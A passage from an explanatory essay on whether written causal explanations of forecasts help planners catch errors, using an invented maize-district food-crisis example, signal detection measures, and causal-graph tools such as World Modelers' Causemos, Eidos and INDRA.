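# Written causal explanations of forecasts and whether they help planners catch errors

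## What a planner is shown and what there is to catch

A written causal explanation of a forecast describes, in ordinary sentences, the causes that should lead to the predicted outcome. It comes with a decision-support forecast, which is a prediction for someone who has to act on it, such as a relief official ordering food, a stock manager ordering parts, or a policy analyst advising a minister. Here, "planner" means any of these people. The planner reads the number and the reasons, then accepts the forecast or queries it.

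Programs that explain their conclusions go back to the 1970s and MYCIN, a medical expert system that reasoned by chaining if-then rules. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, recounts how MYCIN's developers first had it print its current rule in English to help with debugging, then gave users two commands. WHY explained why the program had asked a question, and HOW explained how it had reached a conclusion. Southwick lists several purposes for such facilities, including assuring users that the reasoning is sound and persuading them to accept a surprising answer. Those two purposes conflict whenever the answer is wrong, because a planner who can follow the reasoning may spot the bad step, but one who merely finds it sensible will go ahead with a bad forecast more confidently than before.

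Southwick recognised that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion while withholding what they would need to refute it, and proposed testing whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. Later researchers often measured acceptance instead. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate a system's output and found that explanations made the advice more acceptable. In auditing, nobody can readily verify whether a judgement was correct. For forecasting, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system), counted an explanation as more effective the less participants changed the forecast it came with. Neither measure distinguishes people who were right to accept the system's output from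 people who were not.

### The forecast and the chain behind it

A forecast can reach a planner as a point (a single figure), as an interval (a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome) or as a probability (the chance that some defined event happens). Published forecasts are often looser than that. In IFPRI's *El Niño and rising fertilizer costs* (2026), researchers for the International Food Policy Research Institute project about 4.6 million more undernourished people in Malawi in 2027. That is a point, and it stands for the average of a set of uncertain scenarios. FEWS NET's *Crisis (IPC Phase 3) anticipated in the south through January* (2026), an outlook for the same country from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, has 1.5 to 1.99 million people needing food assistance between October and January. It is a range with no stated chance that the truth lies inside it. (The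 two figures count different things over different periods, so they don't contradict each other.)

The network's analysts also publish the causal chain behind their range, a sequence of events or conditions that should each cause the next and end in the forecast outcome. Each cause-to-effect step is a link. The Malawi chain, much shortened, starts with a strengthening El Niño, which delays and reduces the rains in the south. Farmers there plant less and hire fewer day labourers. Poor households therefore earn less, just as their own stocks run out after a poor southern harvest and maize sells for about 65% more than its five-year average. They cannot buy enough food, and several districts enter "Crisis", the third of five phases on the international scale for acute food insecurity. Analysts take such chains from a causal graph, a network of factors joined by arrows. They draw the graph by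 hand or, as in the US defence research programme World Modelers, partly by machine.

FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* describes an eight-step method. Analysts classify the present situation, state their assumptions, work out what those assumptions mean for households' income and food, classify the result, and finally name events that could change it. The network calls the method, at its core, an "if-then" statement.

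The written chain gives the planner specific steps to dispute. A planner shown only a range can do little more than feel that it is too high or too low, but one who also sees the chain and knows that southern farms are hiring as usual can question the step about wages. *AI and Global Food Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that decision-makers may misunderstand or misapply AI-enabled forecasts if nobody communicates the assumptions and limits clearly. Whether a written chain prevents these mistakes needs separate evidence.

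### An invented food crisis

Real outlooks are long, and it is hard to know at the time which of their steps are false. Errors are easier to tell apart in a small, invented case, so the district, figures and forecast below are all made up.

In July a relief official in a maize-growing district of 400,000 people receives a forecast that 120,000 of them will be in food crisis next January. As an interval, there is a 90% chance that the number will lie between 80,000 and 160,000. As a probability, there is an 80% chance that it will pass 100,000, the level at which the official's agency imports food. The explanation reads:

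> Rainfall last season was 30% below average. The maize harvest was therefore a quarter smaller than usual. Because less maize is on sale, its price will rise by 40% before January. Poor households will then be unable to buy enough to eat.

The official is considering whether to import 4,000 tonnes of maize as food aid and hand it out free from January to April.

### Trace, justification and strategy

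Researchers on expert systems long ago sorted explanations by what they explain. Gönül and colleagues carry the division over to forecasting systems. A trace explanation is an account of how the system reached its answer, step by step. A justification explanation gives reasons to believe the answer, usually causes in the world. A strategic explanation describes the overall plan of attack. For the invented forecast, one line of each might be:

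- Trace: "The model combined the rainfall total, the harvest estimate and last year's caseload, and returned 120,000."
- Justification: "Low rainfall cut the harvest, which pushes the price of maize beyond what poor households can pay."
- Strategic: "The system examined the harvest first, because most past crises here began with a bad harvest, and only then looked at wages."

Traces take the least effort to produce, since the system generates them as it runs, but they can be useless to an outsider. Southwick repeats an example from MYCIN, which had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. A trace can only show that rule. The people who wrote it knew that the drug discolours young children's teeth, but they didn't include that reason in the program.

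A written causal chain is a justification. It is also a trace only if the system computed its forecast through those links, for instance by estimating the harvest from the rain, the price from the harvest, and the number of hungry households from the price. Many systems don't work this way. Their explanations are post-hoc, written by a separate process after the system has settled on its forecast. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which a second process constructs afterwards. Wick thought this separation could be an advantage, because the second process can replace an incomprehensible method with one the reader understands. Human experts do much the same when they use textbook knowledge to fill gaps in their memory of solving a problem.

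When a second process writes the explanation, how much of the forecasting system's own reasoning it includes depends on what that process was given. An explanation that rewords or shortens the trace of the system's reasoning still reports that reasoning. One that connects a few recorded steps with plausible guesses reports it in part, and one whose content comes entirely from elsewhere reports none of it. For example, a language model might receive "120,000 people, January" and some news reports, then write a sensible causal chain ending in that number.

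Such a chain can still be true. Its validity is the degree to which its causal claims hold in the world, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what determined the forecast. Suppose the 120,000 came from a formula that extends the trend of the last three years' caseloads without using rain or prices. An official who discovers that the rainfall was normal has a good reason to doubt the crisis, but correcting the rainfall figure would leave the forecast at 120,000. An official who checks every sentence and finds it sound has still not checked the formula. Tests of faithfulness are meant to detect this mismatch between the explanation and the formula before a planner relies on the text.

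### Five different errors

The simplest error is a wrong number. Suppose the forecast is 120,000 people in crisis, but the true figure is 60,000 because an analyst counted one town's households twice, even though every sentence of the explanation is correct. What counts as "wrong" should be settled beforehand. A true figure of 118,000 wouldn't matter. A good 90% interval misses one time in ten, so one miss proves little, and a single outcome is weak evidence against a probability of 80%. Planners can count a number as wrong if the right one would have led to a different decision, as 60,000 would here.

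A false fact is a mistaken statement about an event or condition in the chain, such as a rainfall figure that is too low because the gauge was broken. Summarising can also introduce such errors. In the Malawi outlook, FEWS NET reports average yields nationally and below-average harvests in the south, so an editor who cut the word "southern" would make a true statement false. Provenance, the record of where each fact or link came from, lets a planner find an error like this.

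A false link is a claim that one real event caused another when it didn't. For example, the harvest did shrink and the price of maize will rise, but the price is rising because a currency shortage has made fuel and transport more expensive. (Malawi has both problems, along with inflation of about 23% in May 2026.) Checking the harvest and the price separately won't reveal the mistake. An official who blames the harvest will expect imported maize to lower the price more than it will.

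A missing link is harder to see, since every sentence in the explanation may be true. In the invented district, farmers who expect another dry season plan to hire fewer labourers, so the poorest households will lose wages as well as pay more for food. The explanation leaves out the lost wages, and only a planner who already knows how those households earn their living can add the missing step.

The last thing to catch is an overlooked effect of the planned action. The plan may do harm even if the forecast and its explanation are entirely right. Free maize that is still being handed out in April, when farmers sell their new crop, lowers the price those farmers get, and they plant less the following season. This is an unintended consequence, an effect other than the action's aim that the planner did not foresee. A causal chain that ends at the crisis cannot show this harm, because the harm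 comes later. A forecast can also mislead planners who don't know whether it already allows for aid. FEWS NET includes assistance that is planned and likely to arrive, and marks the areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without it.

These errors can occur separately. The rainfall figure might be false and the forecast of 120,000 still right, because another mistake offsets it. A planner who catches the false figure and rejects the forecast because of it would then be rejecting a correct forecast. A claim that explanations "help people find mistakes" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which mistakes.

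### Counting catches and false alarms

Error detection means querying or rejecting a forecast, fact or link that is wrong, while a false alarm means querying or rejecting one that is right. Both need counting, because a planner who queries everything catches every error but also raises a false alarm about everything that is right. Overreliance, the opposite habit, means following the system's advice when it is wrong. Reassurance is broader and means greater acceptance of forecasts, whether they are right or wrong.

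Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates two things that these counts mix together, sensitivity and the criterion. A planner finds some forecasts more believable than others. Right forecasts seem more believable than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The planner accepts any forecast whose believability is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two groups' average believability, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold.

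*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) illustrates the difference with factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually they have become less willing to call an item faulty, while their sensitivity has not declined, so a remedy for poor eyesight would fail.

For a planner who accepts or queries forecasts, the formulas are:

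d' = z(share of right forecasts accepted) − z(share of wrong forecasts accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right forecasts accepted) + z(share of wrong forecasts accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d' of zero means the planner cannot tell right forecasts from wrong ones. The planner leans towards accepting forecasts if c is negative and towards doubting them if c is positive.

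Papers in this literature use "false alarm" in different senses. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct advice as a "hit" and following incorrect advice as a "false alarm". *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the person as a detector of errors, so a false alarm means reporting an error where there is none, and response bias means a readiness to report errors. Switching between the two conventions leaves sensitivity (d') unchanged and reverses the sign of response bias (c).

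Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's first judgement, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, meaning that people were weak at telling right answers from wrong ones and strongly inclined to keep their own.

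### Two hundred forecasts

Suppose the relief agency reviews 200 forecasts, 10 of which are wrong, first without explanations and then with them. These figures are also invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts queried (of 10) | 5 | 4 |
| Right forecasts queried (of 190) | 38 | 19 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 157 (78.5%) | 175 (87.5%) |
| Right forecasts accepted | 80% | 90% |
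| Wrong forecasts accepted | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, c | −0.42 | −0.77 |

A correct decision is either accepting a right forecast or querying a wrong one, so planners make 152 + 5 = 157 correct decisions without explanations and 171 + 4 = 175 with them. Sensitivity rises from 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 to 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Planners catch four errors with explanations instead of five, but a vendor could still truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy by nine percentage points and made planners better at telling good forecasts from bad.

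Accuracy is the easiest of these figures to dismiss, because a planner who accepted all 200 forecasts unread would score 95%, higher than the accuracy in either column, without catching any errors. The rise in accuracy in the table depends on errors being rare. If 100 of the 200 forecasts had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given 65% accuracy both with and without explanations.

The number of errors caught has the opposite weakness, since a planner can maximise it by flagging every forecast. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing work tests for people using AI assistants, also uses signal detection theory to model tasks in which a candidate checks something.

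Planners' d' does improve with explanations. If the planners with explanations had still queried 20% of the right forecasts, a d' of 1.03 implies they would have caught 57% of the wrong ones, up from 50%. On this reading, the explanations made planners better at telling wrong forecasts from right ones but also less willing to query, and the second effect was larger. The remedy might then be to get planners to query more readily, without changing the explanations.

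But the improvement is less certain than it appears. Acceptance rose by ten points for both right and wrong forecasts, so the gap between the two rates is 30 points in both columns, and it looks as if the explanations only reassured planners. The gain in d' appears only because moving from 80% to 90% is a longer step along a bell curve than moving from 50% to 60%. Stanislaw and Todorov don't recommend plain subtraction, which mixes sensitivity with bias. But they also warn that d' is free of bias only if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which is often doubtful and can't be tested with yes-or-no answers. To test it, researchers would have to ask planners to rate their confidence on a scale.

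With only ten wrong forecasts, chance also matters a great deal. One more catch in the right-hand column would raise d' to 1.28, and one fewer would lower it to 0.76, below the figure without explanations.

Even a perfectly measured d' does not measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the explanations, the agency made 19 fewer needless queries but missed one more error. The explanations therefore did more good than harm only if a missed error is less than 19 times as bad as a needless query. A stock manager ordering cheap screws should probably accept that trade, but a relief official should probably refuse it, because a query takes an analyst's afternoon and a missed error may leave thousands of people without food.

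The table covers only wrong numbers. False facts and false links would each need their own pair of rates, which could move in a different direction. Missing links and overlooked effects fit this scheme less easily because the page contains no item for the planner to accept or query. Someone has to list the real omissions beforehand, then count how many of them planners name unprompted and how many of the planners' other suggestions are mistaken.

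## Building a causal graph from documents, data and experts

Husain, Proulx and colleagues (2021), in *A Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics Approach for Qualitative Causal Modeling*, explain that building causal graphs by hand tends to take too long for a crisis. They give the example of the British Foresight programme's map of the causes of obesity, for which a hundred experts spent six months gathering data, assembling models and studying possible policies.

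The World Modelers programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tried to shorten that work. The agency's public summary, *World Modelers*, sets a target of producing quantitative projections within weeks or even hours for questions one to five years ahead, with food insecurity as the first use. Joshua Elliott of DARPA said in a talk that the goal was to identify the unintended consequences of interventions. Several teams wrote software that extracts causal statements from documents, and Uncharted Software built Causemos, the platform in which analysts assemble those statements into a graph. Other teams supplied models built from data. *DARPA World Modelers*, from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), describes 13 that AIR made for East Africa. Some use the outputs of others, so a predicted crop yield can be used to predict malnutrition.

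### Choosing the outcome and the factors

Analysts can count an outcome such as "the number of people in Phase 3 or worse in this district in January", whereas "food security" is too vague because two analysts could disagree about whether it had worsened that month.

The factors need to be defined with the same care. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018), a paper on building graphs from experts' discussions, uses a running example in which an advocate says that food insecurity stems from having too little money for food. The modellers turn this remark into two factors. Disposable income is the average income available for buying food in a neighbourhood, and food insecurity is the rate at which families and individuals lack access to enough food. Once these definitions are written down, people can object to them, for example by pointing out that average income can rise while the poorest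 households lose income.

Adding factors to a causal graph doesn't always help. Kipersztok, in *Requirements for Developing Strategic Decision Facilitation and Event Prediction Tools*, a paper from Boeing's research arm, cites psychology experiments in which extra variables made experts more confident without necessarily making them more accurate. The Boeing system therefore lets users draw as many factors as they like, then selects those relevant to each question. Whole branches can also go missing when a team draws only what it already knows. Husain and colleagues found in interviews that analysts with little time often restrict themselves to a few key factors and often work outside their own expertise.

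### Extracting causal statements from text

*Eidos, INDRA, & Delphi* (Sharp, Pyarelal and colleagues, 2019) describes three programs from World Modelers that together turn text into a forecast. Eidos reads the text. In the paper's example, a sentence reports that significantly increased conflict in South Sudan forced many families to flee in 2017. The word "forced" triggers a rule that marks "conflict" as the cause and "families" as the effect. Eidos then uses the sentence's grammar to expand both, so that "families" becomes "many families to flee in 2017". It records that the conflict increased, stores the word "significantly" for later use, and attaches the place and date.

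Eidos users can see which rule produced each link and edit a bad rule. But Eidos only finds a link when the cause and effect appear in the same sentence, and its rules pick up statements of correlation as well as causation.

A sentence, even when read correctly, shows only what somebody claimed. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) accounts for this in its graph of 198,641 relationships, taken from the titles of posts in Reddit's science forum. Each link means "this source claims that A causes B" or "this source claims that A does not cause B". Most earlier collections left out the denials, and programs trained without denials tend to misread them as assertions. Leaving out a few words can also reverse a claim. One title reports that eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy, which makes no sense without "in infancy".

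Language models can find causes that a text implies without stating, which fixed rules miss, but they are far from reliable at it. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested models on a benchmark built from academic papers, and the best model had an average F1 score of 0.535 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted links that are right) with recall (the share of real links that the model found).

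A model can also get a link right without having found it in the documents. Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, tested for this with about 20,000 posts on Hurricanes Irma and Harvey. They built a reference graph for each hurricane by taking a general diagram of how storms do damage and keeping only the links that official post-storm reports supported. Each model received the list of factors and had to work out the links. The researchers then repeated the test with web search switched off, using several hundred posts per hurricane that contained no useful information about the disaster. Each cell shows precision and then recall for links, as percentages averaged over ten runs.

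| | Irma, disaster posts | Irma, uninformative posts | Harvey, disaster posts | Harvey, uninformative posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64%, 45% | 100%, 28% | 66%, 37% | 47%, 13% |
| Grok 4.3 | 63%, 57% | 80%, 25% | 62%, 44% | no graph |
| Mistral-7B | 21%, 20% | 17%, 5% | 36%, 20% | 43%, 11% |

With nothing to go on, GPT-5.5 still found 28% of the Irma links and made no mistakes. That is well over half of what it found with the real posts. The prompt named the hurricane, and the official reports had been public for years, so the model may simply have remembered them. Grok 4.3 declined to draw a graph for Harvey, which Jeong and colleagues count in its favour, although it did draw one for Irma. (Its higher recall with the disaster posts is hard to interpret, because it could search social media directly and the other two could not.)

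Remembered links are a problem for planners because they describe how such disasters usually unfold. A usual link may not hold in a new crisis, but the model will still add it to the graph. A buyer can run the same check on any extractor by giving it irrelevant documents and seeing whether it still produces a graph.

*How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) prevents models from relying on prior knowledge by using made-up words such as "exemintes" and "priaries" in its test passages ("SD" stands for system dynamics, a method of modelling feedback). In one test, Llama 3.3 had to extract a loop of six links and returned five links that weren't in the correct answer. In other tests, it found the link but got the sign wrong.

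Some researchers have tried to improve extraction by splitting the job up. Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, gave four copies of a language model different things to look for:

- whether one event came before the other
- whether the same people or things took part in both
- whether the second event would have happened without the first
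- whether some unstated piece of common knowledge connects them

The four copies compare answers for up to three rounds, and a fifth decides any remaining disagreements. On pairs of news events that people had scored for causality, GPT-4o classified 71% correctly when asked directly and 79% with this arrangement (averaging its accuracy on causal and non-causal pairs). Copies that discussed the pairs without special roles reached 75%, so about half of the gain came from discussion alone.

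Koupaee and colleagues also used the graphs to forecast, counting an event as likely if the model could place it at the end of a chain. This method got 62.7% of questions right, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4 without a graph, 67.4% for an older model trained specifically for the task and 74.6% for people. The graphs don't distinguish weak causes from strong ones.

*Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, a system that uses no documents. It prompts a language model for thousands of causal statements and joins them into one graph. This is an easy way to get ideas for factors, but a planner who doubts a link has no source document to check.

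### Merging names and counting the evidence

One report refers to "maize prices", another to "the cost of corn" and a third to "food inflation". If the software treats these as three factors, the evidence is split between them and causal chains are broken. Eidos converts each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then finds the closest match in a fixed list of concepts. It can match a phrase to the wrong concept when the wording is similar. In an example from Husain and colleagues, the software has filed several statements about labour supply under food supply, and an analyst has to move them.

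INDRA, the second World Modelers program, merges statements that make the same claim and keeps every source sentence as provenance. It also flags contradictions and gives each statement a "belief" score. The score depends on how often the reading software makes mistakes, which Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, studied in biology, where INDRA began. Their default model is:

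probability that a statement is wrong = s + (1 − s) × r^k

Here k is the number of sentences that mention the statement. The random error rate, r, covers one-off misreadings, which matter less as mentions accumulate. The systematic error rate, s, covers misreadings that the software repeats every time. With invented rates of 30% for r and 5% for s, a statement with one mention has a 34% chance of being wrong. That chance falls to 14% with two mentions and 5% with five, and stays at 5% with any further mentions.

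Bachman and colleagues found a systematic error in the output of one reading program. The program extracted the same claim from ten different papers, that two enzymes, MAOA and MAOB, bind to each other. All ten extractions were wrong, because the papers reported a statistical "association" and the program treated the word as physical binding. For another program, a second mention made a statement more reliable, but further mentions added little reliability unless a different program had also extracted the statement.

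Counting mentions can overstate the evidence for a claim even when the software reads every document correctly. If five agencies quote the same market survey, the belief score goes up, although only one team visited the market. The score estimates whether the software has understood its sources, so it can be high even if the survey was wrong. Provenance therefore has to lead back to the original survey, so that an analyst can see that the five mentions are one piece of evidence.

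### Direction, sign, strength and delay

Once analysts have identified the factors and claims, they need to give each link a direction (which factor is the cause), a sign, a strength and a delay. The sign is positive if the two factors move the same way and negative if they move in opposite ways. Text often supplies the direction and sign but rarely the strength or delay, so analysts turn to data or experts for those.

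Data can show that a factor predicts an outcome without showing that it causes it. Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, trained models to forecast food crises using records from 80 countries. They then estimated how much the forecasts relied on each factor and how much a sudden change in that factor altered the chance of a crisis three months later. The forecasts relied most on the level of food prices, yet that level had no detectable causal effect. Conflict events were among the weakest predictors, but they raised the chance of a crisis by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

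The likely reason is that high prices mark places that are in trouble year after year. This makes prices useful for predicting where the next crisis will be, but much less useful for deciding what to do about it. An analyst who built the graph from the forecasting model's most predictive factors would show a strong causal link from prices to crises, even though the evidence for one is weak. The causal estimates are also uncertain. Machefer and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor could explain some of them away if it made both the shock and the crisis only 20 to 40% more likely.

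The strength of a causal link can also vary with the size of the shock. In the same study, severe rainfall deficits raised the chance of crisis by 1.9 percentage points, but each extra bit of dryness had no significant effect. Giving each link in a graph a single strength implies that three small shortfalls do as much harm as one large one.

Causal links also vary by place. *Assessing the Causal Impact of Humanitarian Aid on Food Security* (2023), a study of the Horn of Africa, found significant effects of aid at district level but not at country level. Small samples, poor data and an imperfect graph may explain the country result, so it isn't evidence that aid does nothing. The difference still suggests that analysts should record where each link is supposed to hold, and be wary of copying one from a national report into a district's graph.

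World Modelers used an unusual method to estimate the strength of causal links from adjectives in text. Delphi, the program that runs the graph, takes a word such as "significant" and looks up how large a change people had in mind when researchers asked them about it. This gives a spread of possible strengths, but the spread reflects how people use English rather than how conflict affects migration. Kipersztok's system has the user enter two numbers per link, a "weight of causal belief" and an expected time to effect. The weight is easy to misunderstand because an analyst may be certain that fuel costs raise the price of maize, but only slightly, and one number can't express both the certainty and the size of the effect.

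### What analysts did in Causemos

An analyst using Causemos types in a factor, chooses from matching concepts and draws arrows between the chosen factors. The platform searches its store of extracted statements and attaches any that support the arrow. A blue arrow means the two factors move in the same direction, and a red one means they move in opposite directions. A grey arrow means the statements conflict and are worth reading. A fainter arrow has a lower belief score, and a dotted black one has no evidence behind it. The analyst can click on an arrow to see the source sentences, then correct a factor, change the sign, discard a statement or delete the arrow.

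The platform also suggests new links, five into each factor and five out of it, ranked by how many statements support them. The suggestions help analysts look beyond their own subject, but the ranking puts a link repeated in many reports ahead of one found in a single careful survey.

Husain and colleagues tested Causemos with 20 technical analysts from East Africa with 10 to 30 years' experience in food-security issues. The five-day test took place by video call and included three two-hour training sessions and two to three hours of practice a day. The analysts modelled and forecast food security in fictional scenarios and looked for the best interventions. At the end of each day they answered questions and commented freely.

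The main result was that analysts could search 40,000 documents and build a graph in 30 to 60 minutes, when the reading alone would previously have taken weeks. They also explored connections they normally had no time for, such as the one between fuel costs and foreign currency reserves. Five analysts named features that made them trust the system, chiefly the evidence behind each link. Four named barriers to trust, including links with thin or missing evidence, and nine analysts reported frustrations, including the time it took to check the evidence.

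The researchers didn't count how many errors the analysts caught, and they didn't report how many of the extracted links were wrong or how many good links the analysts rejected by mistake. The study had no comparison group, and because the scenarios were fictional, the forecasts couldn't be compared with real outcomes. A misfiled statement about labour supply could easily have served as a seeded error (a known mistake planted to see whether reviewers find it).

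Other accounts of the programme have the same gap. *Towards a Paradigm for Visual Modeling* (Husain, 2020) mentions successful trials with stakeholders in Ethiopia but gives no figures. MITRE, which evaluated World Modelers technology for DARPA, examined the Eidos, INDRA and Delphi programs on a graph of about 20 factors. Sharp and colleagues describe that evaluation as qualitative. MITRE liked being able to trace each link to its source and found the direction of the forecasts plausible, but had difficulty following how Delphi set its starting values and strengths.

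### Tracing a projection by hand

The graph for the invented maize district in the previous section is small enough to calculate by hand. The strengths and sources below are also invented.

| Link | Sign | Strength | Delay | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall → harvest | + | 1% less rain gives 0.83% less maize | 3 months | 15 years of district yield records |
| Harvest → price | − | 1% less maize gives a 1.6% higher price | 3 to 6 months | Two market reports, one trader |
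| Price → people in crisis | + | 1% higher price adds 2,000 people | 1 month | One household survey |

Multiplying the signs along the chain gives the overall direction. Plus times minus times plus is minus, so less rain means more people in crisis. Signs alone are enough only when every path gives the same direction. A higher price also means more income for farmers who have maize to sell, which should reduce the number of people in crisis. With that path added, the analyst would need to know the strength of each effect to work out the overall direction.

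The strengths determine the size of the forecast. Rainfall was 30% below average, so the harvest falls by 30 × 0.83, or about 25%. The price rises by 25 × 1.6 = 40%. That adds 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 people to the 40,000 who are in crisis in a normal January, for a forecast of 120,000.

The weakest evidence in the table is for the link from harvest to price. If its true strength could be anywhere between 1.2 and 2.0, the forecast could range from 100,000 to 140,000. Delphi accounts for this uncertainty by giving each link's strength a range of possible values and reporting the forecast with an uncertainty band. However, MITRE noted that the final model omitted some of the uncertainty from the reading stage.

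To represent an intervention, the analyst changes one factor and recalculates everything downstream of it. Suppose the relief official decides to sell the 4,000 tonnes of imported maize through local traders in the autumn, instead of giving it away from January. The district normally harvests 40,000 tonnes, so the sale cuts the shortfall from 25% to 15%. The price then rises by 24% instead of 40%, and the number in crisis comes to 88,000, below the 100,000 at which the agency acts. (If the government fixed the price by law, the analyst would have to delete the arrow from harvest to price first, since the harvest would no longer determine it.)

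Suppose the graph has the causes of the price rise wrong. Higher fuel prices cause half of the 40% rise, and the harvest's strength is 0.8, half the figure in the table. Without the sale, the forecast is still a 40% rise (25 × 0.8 + 20) and 120,000 people in crisis. With the sale, the price rises by 32% (15 × 0.8 + 20), and 104,000 people are in crisis. The two graphs lead to different conclusions about whether the plan will work, but they give the same forecast for January if the official does nothing, so the official could not use a good record of past forecasts to decide which one to trust.

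Loops also cause trouble. For example, a low price discourages planting, which makes the next harvest smaller and raises the price again. Causal loop diagrams, which *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) describes as a foundational tool of system dynamics, keep such loops. Causemos graphs must be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows returns to where it started. Kipersztok's system lets users draw loops but converts the relevant part of the graph to an acyclic one before making a prediction.

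An analyst can keep the effect of price on planting in an acyclic graph by splitting the price into this year's price and next year's price, so that the arrows always run forward in time. Deleting the arrow from price to planting is quicker. With the imported maize on sale, January's forecast would still be 88,000 people, and the official could not tell from that figure that the lower price could shrink the next harvest.

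## Turning a forecast into a written explanation

The causal graph for the invented maize district forecasts 120,000 people in crisis, but its output is a table of signs and strengths. A person or a program has to turn that table into sentences a relief official can read. Other systems have no causal graph, only a statistical formula or a language model that generates a numerical forecast from news reports.

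The order of writing matters, as well as the material the writer was given. The text can influence the forecast number only if it is written first.

### Templates and scenarios

A template is a fixed sentence with blanks. For the maize district, a program could fill the blanks like this (its insertions are in italics):

> Rainfall was *30%* below average, so the harvest will be *25%* smaller than usual. The price of maize will therefore rise by *40%*, which adds *80,000* people to the *40,000* who are in crisis in a normal January.

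The program writes this explanation after calculating the forecast, but it copies every figure from the calculation. If the official disputes the 25%, an analyst can change it, and both the forecast and the text will change. The text is faithful to the calculation, but its causal claim may not be valid. If fuel costs caused half of the price rise, the program will still print "therefore", because that word was part of the template before this year's data existed.

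The template also produces only one story, although the forecast gave a 20% chance that the number in crisis would stay below 100,000. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013, though the work dates from about 1990) describes a program called QIQ that writes out the competing stories. Henrion and Druzdzel first had people think aloud about small puzzles, such as whether a man sneezing in a stranger's house has a cold or is allergic to a cat. People often imagined one or more complete stories that fitted the evidence, then compared how likely the stories were.

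QIQ does something similar with a belief network, a causal graph that also stores how probable each effect is given its causes:

1. It fixes what is already known and drops any factor that makes no difference to the question.
2. It finds the probability of each possible combination of the remaining factors by multiplying the probabilities of the events in it.
3. It separates the combinations in which the outcome happens from those in which it doesn't, and lists the most probable in each group. The rest become "other" once they make up less than 15% of their group.
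4. It compares the leading scenarios, mentioning only events whose probabilities differ by a factor of more than 1.2. Points in favour of the likelier scenario follow the word "because", and points against it follow "although".

Suppose the small harvest in the maize district is known, but nobody knows how much maize traders will bring from elsewhere. There is a 20% chance that they bring plenty. The price has a 90% chance of jumping if they bring little and 40% if they bring plenty. More than 100,000 people will be in crisis with a probability of 98% if the price jumps and 8% if it doesn't. In QIQ's style, the explanation would be:

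> More than 100,000 people are likely to be in crisis (p = 0.80). In scenario A (0.71), traders bring little maize, so the price jumps and poor households cannot buy enough. Other, less probable scenarios with this outcome add 0.09. The number in crisis is 100,000 or fewer in scenario B (0.11), where traders bring plenty of maize, so the price does not jump, and in scenario C (0.07), where traders bring little maize but the price does not jump. Other, less probable scenarios with this outcome add 0.02. Scenario A is much more likely than B because traders are more likely to bring little maize than plenty (0.80 versus 0.20), and a price jump in A is more likely than no jump in B (0.90 versus 0.60).

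With Scenario B, the official can check whether lorries full of maize are already arriving from the next district. If they are, the probability of passing 100,000 falls from 80% to 44%. The template alone would have given the official no reason to ask about traders.

Sorting scenarios by probability can hide rare disasters under "other". Henrion and Druzdzel suggest ranking scenarios by their consequences as well, since an unlikely scenario that ends in death may deserve mention more than a likely but harmless one. They also warn that people in different professions mean different things by phrases such as "fairly unlikely". QIQ, which can print that phrase for a probability of 0.44, can therefore show the number alongside it.

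QIQ has a second style, which follows a new piece of evidence through the graph one step at a time. Suppose the official has taken September's high prices as a sign of a poor harvest, then hears about a fuel shortage:

> The fuel shortage helps explain the high price, so the price is weaker evidence of a poor harvest. This makes a poor harvest less likely.

This pattern is called explaining away, and it could help an official notice a false link, but only if someone included fuel as a factor in the graph. The method gives only the direction of each change. As published, it also requires yes-or-no factors and a graph with at most one path between any two of them.

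Henrion and Druzdzel mention an early experiment that suggested such explanations improve users' insight, but say firmer conclusions need larger comparisons. They don't report whether anyone caught a mistake.

Papamichail and French's report generator for nuclear emergencies explains a ranking of plans, such as evacuating people or telling them to stay indoors. The underlying model scores each plan on several criteria, weights the scores and adds them up. The generator then puts into words which criteria placed one plan above another. Martel describes a similar automated explanation for military courses of action. For the maize district, such a report might read:

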